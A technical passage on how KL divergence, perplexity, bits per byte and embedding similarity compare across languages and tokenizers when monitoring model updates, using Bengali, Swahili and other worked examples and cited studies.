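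| | Tokens | Total divergence | Average per token | Alarm at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 0.4 | 0.020 | yes |
| Bengali, premium 1.56 | 31 | 0.4 | 0.013 | yes |
| Bengali, premium 4.5 | 90 | 0.4 | 0.0044 | no |

The update changed the sentence by the same total amount each time, yet the English per-token average is twice the threshold and the last Bengali average is less than half of it. A total of 0.4 nats averages below the threshold in any sentence longer than 40 tokens, which is twice the English length, so the update goes undetected once the premium exceeds 2.

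Writing $S_\ell$ and $M_\ell$ for the total and the average in language $\ell$, and $P_\ell$ for the token premium,

$$\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{en}}} = \frac{S_\ell / S_{\text{en}}}{P_\ell}$$

Two languages get the same average only if total divergence grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Using the sum instead of the average would remove the discrepancy in the example, but only because the example assumes equal totals. If the update instead moved every token by 0.02 nats, the averages would agree, but the totals would be 0.4 nats for the 20-token English sentence and 1.8 for the 90-token Bengali sentence. The developer can't determine from the token premium alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

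Pooling languages can hide the change altogether. If a test set contains one 90-token Bengali sentence for every 20-token English one, Bengali supplies 82% of the positions. The average over all positions is 0.8/110, or 0.0073, which is too low to trigger the alarm for either language. Averaging within each sentence, then across sentences, gives 0.0122, which triggers it.

### Metrics that rise with length

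Some monitors only check whether anything changed. If each token differs independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one difference in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The next table uses $p = 0.01$ and the same three sentence lengths. In every case, the first difference takes an average of 100 tokens to appear, and the table also converts this average into sentences.

| | English, 20 tokens | Bengali, 31 tokens | Bengali, 90 tokens |
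|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one difference | 18% | 27% | 60% |
| Sentences until the first difference | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Here 1% of tokens differ in all three cases, so a metric based on that share would be the same for all three languages. An exact-match test, which counts a sentence as changed unless both versions produce it identically, would count more than three times as many changed Bengali sentences, at 90 tokens each, as English ones. Real differences tend to cluster, which would make this gap smaller.

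Exact match is also very strict. In the teacher-forced comparison by Helcig and colleagues, each of the 15 answers had between 1 and 20 positions where the compressed copy ranked a different token first. If both models had always output their top-ranked token, all 15 answers would have failed exact match. Yet the differences were minor changes in wording and punctuation, and the copy kept 99.3% of the original's benchmark accuracy.

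Another metric is the position of the first token that differs. If each token has a 1% chance of differing, this position averages 100 in every language, but 100 tokens hold five English sentences and barely more than one 90-token Bengali sentence. If the languages instead share the same chance of a difference per sentence, the metric makes Bengali look much more stable. For example, if 18% of sentences change in both, the first difference comes after about 100 tokens in English and 450 in Bengali. A cap on answer length adds to the problem, since 128 tokens cover six English sentences but fewer than one and a half Bengali ones.

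Edit distance is the number of tokens you need to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. Replacing a word might take one edit in English and five in Bengali. Dividing by the length of the answer corrects for this if the tokenizer splits all words into about the same number of tokens, but that doesn't hold for text that mixes scripts. In a Bengali explanation of Python errors, an error name in Latin letters may take one or two tokens while the Bengali word next to it takes five. Changing the error name would then count for less than changing the Bengali word, even if it is the more serious mistake.

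The maximum divergence can also rise with length. If every position has a 1% chance of exceeding 0.5 nats, the percentages in the table are also the chances that the maximum exceeds 0.5 nats. Word endings whose predicted distributions never change don't raise this chance, so the maximum is safer than exact match when the extra tokens are predictable.

Measuring divergence only at the first token avoids both dilution and accumulation. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses such a measure, the KL divergence between fine-tuned and original versions of Llama-3-8B on the first predicted token. But how much of the answer the first token contains depends on the language and tokenizer. An English answer of "Yes" or "No" puts the whole decision in the first token. The Odia words for yes (ହଁ) and no (ନା) begin with the same two bytes, so under a tokenizer that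 splits letters into bytes, a model could switch from yes to no while its first-token divergence stayed near zero.

### Why KL divergence is preferred for judging compression

Comparing accuracy before and after an update is simpler than computing token-level divergence, but it can miss many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization schemes to older models and tested them on seven English tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

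The flips nearly cancel because models choose wrong answers by smaller probability margins than right ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-2-70B's preferred option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme therefore changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones. With four options per question, about a third of the changed wrong answers would become right by chance.

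Perplexity can hide changes in a similar way. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one token in a text from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises that of another from 0.2 to 0.4. Their product is 0.1 before and after, so perplexity stays the same. Changes can't cancel like this in KL divergence, because its value at each position is never negative. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the share of flipped answers on MMLU. Compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4.

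This is a good argument for using KL divergence instead of accuracy to compare versions of a model on the same text, but it doesn't make the average comparable between languages. Dutta and colleagues average within each answer option first, so long options don't outweigh short ones, but a long option still has a lower average if its extra tokens are predictable.

### The 0.01 limit

The threshold in the worked example comes from Helcig and colleagues. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and measured both KL divergence per token and accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, math, code and retrieval. Every model kept its accuracy while divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, math and code were more sensitive than retrieval, and larger models tolerated more divergence than smaller ones.

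A score below 0.01 is stronger evidence of safety than a score above 0.01 is of harm. In the same study, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 97.9% of its accuracy at a divergence of 0.017, while a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% at a higher divergence of 0.024.

The limit is based on tests with ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, MMLU, TriviaQA, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MBPP and NeedleBench. These benchmarks are in English, except that NeedleBench also has a Chinese part. Helcig and colleagues report no results by language, and there is no evidence here that accuracy in Bengali or Swahili is preserved below 0.01.

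The limit would also be looser for Bengali. It allows 0.2 nats of total divergence in the 20-token English sentence, 0.31 in the 31-token Bengali one and 0.9 in the 90-token Bengali one. The total divergence, averaged over sentences the old version writes, limits how far apart the two versions' distributions over whole sentences can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which gives 0.32 for English and 0.67 for the 90-token Bengali. These upper bounds are loose, so the actual distances could differ by less.

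For very mild compression, Helcig and colleagues prefer the expected acceptance rate, which is one minus the total variation distance at each position, averaged over positions. A rate of 0.99 means that the original and compressed models would pick the same token 99% of the time if one matched their random choices as closely as possible. They treat about 0.99 as the point where a compressed model becomes practically indistinguishable from the original. If disagreements were independent, this would be the 1% rate from the earlier table, and about 82% of 20-token sentences would come out identical, but only 40% of 90-token ones. A compressed model could therefore meet this standard in both languages and still give Bengali users different sentences more than half the time.

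### Measurements by language

Measuring per-token KL divergence between two versions of a model on parallel text, separately for each language, would show whether real updates are closer to equal totals or to equal averages. No such measurement appears to have been published. The closest published measurements pool several languages, compare different models, or use a different metric.

localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* has direct measurements of KL divergence, with the languages pooled. localbench, a newsletter that tests compressed models, compared an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B with the original on about 250,000 tokens of prompts. The average divergence per token was 0.222 for non-Latin scripts, 0.069 for science questions and 0.078 for prompts that involve calling software tools. If dilution were the main effect, the non-Latin score should have been lower than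 the others. But the category combines Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Cyrillic and other scripts, and its prompts aren't translations of the science questions. Long documents scored higher still (0.466), so the kind of text clearly matters as well.

All of these scores are far above 0.01, even though 8-bit compression is usually mild. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* attributes the high values to its prompts, which are realistic conversations of up to about 30,000 tokens, while most other tests use short Wikipedia passages. A limit of 0.01 therefore needs rechecking on a new kind of text, even in the same language.

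Non-Latin text doesn't always show high divergence. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* tests the effect of compressing the cache where the models store intermediate results for earlier tokens. Gemma's divergence rose in every category. Qwen 3.6's stayed near zero except on long documents and tool calling, so non-Latin scripts were hardly affected.

*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for 13 languages, but it compares a large model with a small one. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, which speeds up the large model. The large model accepts more drafts when the two models' predictions are closer. On ordinary text in each language, the KL divergence between the two models tended to be higher for languages with less text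 online. Paudel and colleagues divided the divergence by the number of characters to control for tokenization, so the result doesn't show what a per-token average would have done. The difference between a large model and a small one is also a poor guide to what an update does to a model.

*The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a per-token acceptance rate of 62.5% in English and a lower rate in Japanese. Splitting words into more tokens would tend to raise this rate, because predictable word endings should be easy to accept. If Japanese words had more such endings, the difference between the two rates would understate the real gap.

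The remaining evidence comes from perplexity. When Thomas compressed Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits, log perplexity rose by 1.47 nats per token in Arabic and 0.30 in English, and it rose less in Korean than in Arabic. For Llama-3.2-3B, the increase was 1.29 in Arabic and 0.33 in English. If Arabic also needs more tokens for the same content, the difference per sentence is even larger. Perplexity can miss changes that KL divergence would detect. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) covers ten languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba, but it too reports perplexity and accuracy.

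The perplexity results suggest that heavy compression of small models raises the score per token outside English by more than dilution over more tokens lowers it, so equal total divergence across languages would be a poor assumption there. It may be a better assumption for a mild update that affects all languages alike. In that case, an English threshold on the average could miss the change in Bengali. Until someone measures this directly, developers should record the total divergence and the token count along with every average.

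## Choosing a unit that is comparable across tokenizers and languages

A developer who has recorded a sentence's total divergence can divide it by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, or leave it undivided. This choice alone can determine whether the same change looks larger in English or in Bengali.

### Tokens, characters, bytes and sentences

In the earlier example, an update added 0.4 nats of divergence to a 20-token English sentence and to its 90-token Bengali translation. Suppose the English sentence has 90 characters of one byte each. The Bengali one has 85 characters but takes 225 bytes, because its 70 letters and signs take three bytes each and its 15 spaces take one each.

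| Divide by | English | Bengali | Bengali relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.0200 | 0.0044 | 0.22 |
| Bytes | 0.0044 | 0.0018 | 0.40 |
| Characters | 0.0044 | 0.0047 | 1.06 |
| Nothing (whole sentence) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The per-character scores are nearly equal here only because the two sentences happen to have similar numbers of characters. A Chinese translation might have only 30, which would make its score three times the English one.

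Most research on these units concerns how well a single model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens, $c$ characters and $b$ bytes, the total surprise is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

and the three common scores are

$$\text{bits per token} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b}$$

Perplexity is $2^{L/n}$, so it also depends on the token count $n$. For a sentence of parallel text, the undivided total $L$ is the sentence-level negative log-likelihood, or sentence total for short.

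*Apples to Apples?* (2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English, to illustrate the problem. The researchers ran the model on the same FLORES sentences in four languages. They also tested whether it scored grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

| Language | Nats per token | Nats per sentence | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.91 | 99 | 97% |
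| Chinese | 3.49 | 278 | 54% |
| Arabic | 2.50 | 251 | 50% |
| Russian | 2.25 | 249 | 43% |

Per token, GPT-2 seems to predict Russian best, although it fails to distinguish grammatical Russian from ungrammatical Russian. Dividing the third column by the second gives about 25 tokens per English sentence and 110 per Russian one. Many of the Russian tokens are fragments of letters, which are easy to predict without any knowledge of Russian. When the scores are totaled by sentence, GPT-2 predicts English far better, which agrees with the grammar test.

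### Fifty models in ten languages

The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?*, from August 2026, used 50 small models with GPT-2's architecture. Each was trained on one language, which avoided any imbalance between languages within a model's training data. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. The training texts were translations of the same sentences, mostly film and television subtitles, with roughly 20 million words per language. Each language had five models, with vocabularies from 8,192 to 81,920 entries.

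The researchers then checked whether each score just tracked text length. In this table, a negative correlation means that longer texts tended to have lower surprise, which makes the model look better.

| Score | Measure of length | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Surprise per token | tokens | −0.93 |
| Sentence total | bytes | 0.14 |
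| Sentence total | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence total | tokens | −0.19 |

None of the three correlations for the sentence total was statistically significant. Bits per byte and bits per character both ranked Chinese last, because the Chinese text is the shortest in both bytes and characters. Surprise per token mostly ranked the models by vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies ahead in every language.

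The correlation of −0.94 comes from ten language averages, because a text has the same number of bytes under every tokenizer. A correlation that large is strong evidence even with ten points, but the evidence for the absence of a correlation elsewhere is weaker. The −0.38 for characters, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.35. The sentence total is clearly less tied to length than the other scores, but it may still depend on length to some degree.

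The −0.94 correlation also comes partly from dividing by bytes. If every language had the same total, that division alone would produce exactly −1. The result shows that byte counts differed more than totals did, but not that the totals measure how well each model learned its language.

A second test, with existing multilingual models, addresses that question more directly. BLOOM's training data was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and less than 1% Arabic, with no Russian. Sentence totals ranked the four languages in the same order, from most to least training data. Bits per byte and bits per character put Chinese last, and the per-token scores put Russian first. These results support using the sentence total, although the test covers only four languages and assumes that more training data means better predictions.

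### Different translations of the same sentence

A sentence total depends on the translator's choices, so a different translation could change the ranking. To test this, the researchers used English sentences with two independent German translations. They also built a best case for German from the lower-scoring translation of each sentence, and a worst case from the higher-scoring one.

With sentence totals, English scored lower than all four German versions. With per-token scores, the order of the two languages depended on the translation, especially for vocabularies of about 33,000 entries or more. Bits per byte and bits per character also gave a consistent order, but a different one from the totals. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at about 500. English and German are closely related, so less similar languages may need more sentences.

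Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that any of these metrics is universally comparable. *Apples to Apples?* gives two reasons. Different metrics rank languages differently, even for the same model and data. Paraphrases within one language also get different scores, though a metric that measured meaning should score them roughly the same, and these differences can change how that language ranks against others.

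*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also ask whether there is a board. Translators have less freedom than people who paraphrase, so translations should vary less.

This reply explains why paraphrases score differently, but it doesn't remove the doubt, because translations can also add or drop information. The researchers accept that including paraphrases might have put the German best case ahead of English. They also accept that sentence totals are fully comparable only if languages express about the same amount of information in the same content, an assumption linguists dispute. For a developer, this means using several hundred sentences and never comparing totals from different translations.

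### The case for bytes

Comparing sentence totals across languages requires good parallel text, which many languages lack, and a monitor used on real conversations has no translations to compare. Bytes can be counted from the text alone.

Shani and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, recommend bytes for a different reason. According to *Apples to Apples?*, they argue that some of the gap between languages comes from design choices such as tokenization, which a fair comparison has to separate from the difficulty of the language itself. The number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and they suggest that bits per byte may be fairer once scores are scaled to a shared unit.

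The byte premium $B_\ell$ offers one way to do that scaling:

$$\frac{L_\ell}{b_\ell} \cdot B_\ell = \frac{L_\ell}{b_{\text{en}}}$$

Multiplying the per-byte value by the byte premium gives the sentence total divided by the length of the English sentence. In the Bengali example, the byte premium is 2.5, and multiplying 0.0018 by 2.5 gives about 0.0044, the English value. Cotterell and colleagues divided by the number of characters in the English translation in 2018. A developer can measure the byte premium once on parallel text and then apply it to ordinary text, but the correction is less accurate when the two kinds of text differ.

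### Untrained models and the tokenizer trilemma

Bits per byte also has a problem within a single language. It depends on the tokenizer, although many papers say it doesn't. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed this in November, in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, by examining the score a model gets before it has learned anything.

An untrained model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so each token costs $\log_2 V$ bits. With $N$ tokens in a text of $b$ bytes, the score is

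$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{b} \cdot \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits. On English web text, the score was lowest with a vocabulary of 24,114 entries, where a token covers about 4.5 bytes and takes 14.6 bits. With about a million entries, a token takes 20 bits but covers only 5.1 bytes.

Schaeffer and Koyejo repeated the calculation for other languages, building a separate vocabulary for each:

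| Language | Vocabulary size with the lowest score | Lowest score | Score at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | no minimum found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

The largest vocabulary had 262,144 entries for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the other languages. Every model in the table is equally useless, so the differences come entirely from the tokenizers and don't show which vocabulary size is best for training a model.

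The low value for Hindi is probably due to the GPT-2 rule used to split text into chunks before merging. That rule separates many Hindi vowel signs from their letters, so tokens can't grow much. They lengthen only from about 3.5 to 4.0 bytes while the vocabulary grows 500-fold.

An untrained model can have an advantage because its tokenizer has single tokens for common words, so choosing tokens at random produces those words more often than choosing bytes at random would. The model and tokenizer together therefore contain information about the language before any training. A tokenizer that cuts text into fixed blocks of bytes contains no such information, and an untrained model using it scores exactly 8 bits per byte for any block length.

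One might hope to find a metric without this flaw. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties it should have:

1. With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
2. If two models assign equal probabilities to every text, their scores are equal too, even when their tokenizers cut the text differently.
3. Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

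They prove that no metric has all three properties if the two tokenizers lose no information and their untrained models make different predictions. Let A and B be the untrained models for the two tokenizers, and suppose the text follows A's predictions. Let C be a third model that uses A's tokenizer but gives every text the same probability as B does. A scores better than C by property 1, and C scores the same as B by property 2, so A scores better than B, which contradicts property 3.

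Bits per byte has properties 1 and 2. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score gives properties 1 and 3 but loses property 2, because two models with identical predictions can then get different scores. Surprise per token has only property 1. The proof assumes that a model can reproduce any distribution exactly, which may not be true of a network of fixed size.

The sentence total has the same flaw as bits per byte, which is just that total divided by the number of bytes. The flaw also affects comparisons between languages. An untrained model's total is $N \log_2 V$, so with a token premium of 4.5, its Bengali total would be 4.5 times the English one. Training removes much of this difference, but perhaps less in a language with little training data.

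Lower bits per byte also doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Meister trained one architecture on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared those models' bits per byte on each benchmark's own text with their benchmark scores, and found correlations ranging from +0.02 on grammar to −0.30 on math. Limisiewicz replied that bits per byte should be measured on held-out training text. On that text, its rank correlation was −0.65 with the math score but much weaker with the other three scores.

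The surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer, measured in bits, has two parts. The first reflects how likely the model was to give any of the listed options, and the second how likely it was to choose the correct one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part. Across 49 models with different tokenizers, most of the variation in bits per byte came from the first. After a change of tokenizer, a change in bits per byte may therefore be weak evidence of whether the answers got better or worse.

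### From scores to changes in scores

The developer wants to know how much a model has changed, and some of these problems disappear when comparing two versions. If both versions use the same tokenizer, the change in bits per byte for language $\ell$ is

$$\frac{L_\ell^{\text{new}}}{b_\ell} - \frac{L_\ell^{\text{old}}}{b_\ell} = \frac{L_\ell^{\text{new}} - L_\ell^{\text{old}}}{b_\ell}$$

The tokenizer's head start, $N_\ell \log_2 V$, is part of both totals, so it cancels. Extra surprise in a translation, for example from a detail the translator added, also cancels if it adds the same number of bits to both totals. The objection about paraphrases is therefore weaker for changes than for scores.

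Subtracting a model's score before an update from its score afterward doesn't cancel the effect of the denominator. Suppose an update adds 4 bits of surprise to a 100-byte English sentence and to its 350-byte translation, which has a byte premium of 3.5. The change is 0.04 bits per byte in English and 0.011 in the other language, so a threshold of 0.02 would detect only the English change. KL divergence between two versions has no baseline difference between languages, because identical models score zero, but dividing it by bytes or tokens introduces the same bias.

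Effects that multiply the score don't cancel either. If an update raised GPT-2's surprisal by 5% in every language, the sentence total would rise by 5 nats in English and 12 in Russian. These changes are equal in relative terms but not in absolute terms, so the developer should decide which matters and specify it when setting the threshold.

Perplexity needs particular care because it grows exponentially with the loss per token. Adding 0.1 nats per token raises any perplexity by about 10.5%, so GPT-2's perplexity would rise by 5.2 in English, where it starts at 49.8, and by only 1.0 in Russian, where it starts at 9.5. The difference in log perplexity is 0.1 in both languages.

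If the update replaces the tokenizer, the head start no longer cancels out. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's tests, two released tokenizers with 200,000 entries each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text before any training. The differences in real updates should be much smaller, since even the worst of Meister's trained models scored only 0.84 bits per byte on held-out text. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the head start remains after training in each language, so a small change in bits per byte after a tokenizer change is hard to interpret.

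### KL divergence per byte

Computing KL divergence per token requires two models to share a vocabulary, but any two models can assign a probability to the same whole text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses these probabilities to estimate KL divergence without matching tokens.

Let $\ell_1(x)$ and $\ell_2(x)$ be the natural logarithms of the probabilities that two models give to text $x$. If both models predict the texts well, then

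$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\ell_1(x) - \ell_2(x)\big)$$

Suppose the differences for four texts are 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats. Their variance is 5, so the estimated divergence is 2.5 nats per text. If the texts average 1,000 bytes, this is 0.0025 nats or 0.0036 bits per byte. A real measurement needs far more texts. The researchers used 10,000, averaging 972 bytes each, which took about ten minutes on one GPU for a model with seven billion parameters.

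The variance ignores anything that shifts every text by the same amount. This removes any constant part of a tokenizer's advantage, but it would also miss an update that made every text equally more likely, so the developer should also report the average difference. The texts should have similar lengths, because if one model gains a fixed amount per byte, the difference will be larger for long texts than for short ones, which inflates the variance.

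The estimate's main weakness for this purpose is its assumption that both models predict the texts well, which is least likely to hold in languages with little training data. The researchers tested the estimate on 287 models that shared Llama 2's tokenizer and found a correlation of 0.90 with another estimate of the divergence. They did not test it between models with different tokenizers, where it would be most useful.

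Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the method to many pairs of models to show what counts as a large value:

| Comparison | Median, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Same training recipe, different random seeds | 0.12 |
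| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit compression | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 |

For comparison, they estimate that the texts themselves contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

These values don't convert directly into a per-token threshold. Helcig and colleagues measured 0.017 nats per token for a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. At about 4.5 bytes per token, that is roughly 0.005 bits per byte, or about a ninetieth of the median in the table. The models, texts and compression methods all differed, but such a large gap suggests that the method of calculation also affects the result. A score is comparable with this scale only if it is calculated in the same way.

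The scale also does not apply directly to other languages. The texts came from the Pile, a mostly English collection, and Kishino and colleagues did not test how the values change with other kinds of text. A developer would need to build a scale for each language from known changes. Using the 1,012 test sentences in FLORES+ instead of 10,000 texts would make the random error about three times as large, even if the sentences were otherwise similar to the Pile texts.

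### Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities

The developer can also convert both models' predictions to bytes, so that both distributions cover the same 256 bytes, and compare them at every position. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this with a single run of the model. Both were developed for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

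Their example is the word *Tiramisu*, which the tokenizer splits into *T*, *iram* and *isu*. After *iram*, the model gives *isu* a probability of 0.5, *isk* 0.125 and *is* 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that don't start with *i*. The probability that the next byte is *i* is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens starting with *i*, which is 0.75. After *i*, the next byte is certain to be *s*, because all three tokens continue with it.

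The third byte's probabilities are harder to compute because the token *is* has already ended, and the byte after it depends on a prediction the model hasn't made yet. The approximate method drops this token and rescales the others, giving *u* a probability of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, and *k* a probability of 0.2. The exact method adds an end-of-token symbol, so *u* gets 0.5/0.75, or 0.667, and *k* and the new symbol get 0.167 each.

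The exact method preserves the model's predictions, but the end-of-token symbols appear wherever that model's tokenizer ends a token. The positions of these symbols would differ between two models with different tokenizers, so the models' distributions still wouldn't match. The approximate method is easier to use for comparing such models, though its errors may vary by language.

Calculating exact probabilities for plain bytes requires running the model again to see what would follow *is*. If the model gave a probability of 0.4 to continuations starting with *u*, the exact value would be $(0.5 + 0.125 \cdot 0.4)/0.75$, or about 0.73. Methods for this exist, but long texts require many extra runs. Fully exact methods also have to include the probability of every way of splitting the text into tokens. The standard split usually has almost all of the probability, but Schaeffer and Koyejo cite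 exceptions for unfamiliar kinds of text and for long, complex words, which are common in some languages.

Another option is to convert one model's predictions into the other's vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each token's probability to its longest prefix in the other vocabulary. If one model gives *meeting* a probability of 0.3 and *meets* 0.1, and the other vocabulary has only *meet*, *ing* and *s*, then *meet* gets 0.4. At the next position, after *meet*, *ing* gets 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

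This conversion is exact when the target token doesn't span several original tokens. That was true at more than 99% of positions in the paper's math and code data, and at the remaining positions the method gives only a lower bound. The share of exact positions could be much lower in a language that the two tokenizers split very differently. If a new tokenizer adds whole Amharic words, for example, the developer should convert the new model's predictions into the old, finer vocabulary rather than the reverse.

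Even in code, one small model learned the larger model's way of splitting text instead of its predictions at positions containing only spaces or tabs, and its pass rate on code fell from 49% to 9%. Excluding those positions prevented this. A change metric could likewise count a difference in how two tokenizers group spaces as a change in behaviour, so the developer should report those positions separately.

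After any conversion, totals are safer than scores based on individual positions. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared byte-level models with token-level models. The byte-level models' surprisal was near zero at many bytes and high at a few, mostly where a new piece of text began. Averaging the byte scores over whole tokens removed most of the difference between the two kinds of model. The largest divergence at any byte, or the share of bytes that changed, can therefore differ from its per-token counterpart even if the total is the same.

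### Which unit to use

The right unit depends on whether the tokenizer, the language or both differ between the scores. "Yes" in the table means the unit itself doesn't distort the comparison. The last column assumes one update with the same tokenizer before and after.

| Unit | Two versions, same text and tokenizer | Two versions, same text, different tokenizers | Changes compared between languages |
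|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Yes | No, the token counts differ | No, biased by the token premium |
| Per character | Yes | Yes, but includes the tokenizer's head start | No, biased by the writing system |
| Per byte | Yes | Yes, but includes the tokenizer's head start | No, biased by the byte premium |
| Per byte, times the byte premium | Yes | Yes, but includes the tokenizer's head start | Approximately, if the premium fits the kind of text |
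| Sentence total on parallel text | Yes | Yes, but includes the tokenizer's head start | Yes, if equal totals should count as equal changes |
| KL divergence per byte, from whole texts | Yes, if both versions predict the text well | Plausible but untested | Only after correcting for the byte premium |

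## Measuring embedding distance against each language's own baseline

Embedding distance is not a sum over tokens, so a developer who uses it doesn't have to choose between tokens, bytes and characters. It also works after a change of tokenizer and on a model behind an API that returns only text. But its scale differs between languages too, because an encoder may place unrelated Swahili texts much closer together than unrelated English ones.

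### Random pairs and a threshold of 0.60

To measure anisotropy in language $\ell$, take $n$ random pairs of texts in that language, embed them with the encoder $f$ and average the cosine similarities:

$$b_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(f(x_i), f(y_i)\big)$$

The result would be about 0 if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. The two texts in a pair are unrelated, so $b_\ell$ also serves as a baseline, the average score for such pairs in that language.

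Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, measured it on Wikipedia sentences in six languages:

| Encoder | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | Sundanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

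XLM-R and multilingual BERT learned by filling in missing words. Multilingual Sentence-BERT is XLM-R trained further on parallel text to give similar sentences similar vectors. All three models are old, but the last row shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a monitor embeds the old and new answers to each prompt with Sentence-BERT and reports a change when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. An update then breaks the model so badly that its new answers are unrelated to the old ones. In English, the similarity of such pairs averages 0.17, so the monitor should flag nearly all of them. In Swahili, it averages 0.59, so the monitor would miss roughly half. If the monitor used XLM-R instead, it would hardly ever report a change in any language.

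### Why unrelated texts get similar embeddings

One cause is outlier dimensions. A dimension is one of the numbers in an embedding, and if it is large and has the same sign for every text, it makes all the vectors point in more similar directions. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so each one's contribution is easy to calculate. In XLM-R's last layer, one dimension out of several hundred contributes 0.89 of the average cosine of 0.99.

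Outliers can't be the whole explanation. Rajaee and Pilehvar's *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that the largest dimension contributed 38.5% of the average cosine in English BERT but at most 4.1% in multilingual BERT, which was still clearly anisotropic. Hämmerl and colleagues found outliers in another version of multilingual BERT, but none contributed more than 0.03 to the last layer's average cosine of 0.61.

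Rare tokens are another possible cause. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yu and colleagues in which the vectors of rare tokens became anisotropic first during training and the rest followed. This would affect languages with little training data more, because most of their tokens are rare. In the table, the average tends to rise as training data shrinks, but there are exceptions. Sundanese had even less data than Swahili and scored far lower in Sentence-BERT. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that bad Swahili data in the extra training may be the reason, though they couldn't check. The value of 0.59 may therefore be peculiar to one encoder.

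Meyer and Buys (2026) provide newer evidence for the link with training data in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*. They compared random pairs of tokens inside nine language models, in 30 languages. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine between pairs had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the amount of web text in each language. The correlation was −0.58 in Qwen 3 8B and only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B, which could be chance with 30 languages. Gemma is the most multilingual of the three families, so better coverage may reduce the problem. Amharic didn't fit the trend, probably because it was the only language in the set with its own script. These results are for internal vectors of models that write text, and a finished text encoder may behave differently.

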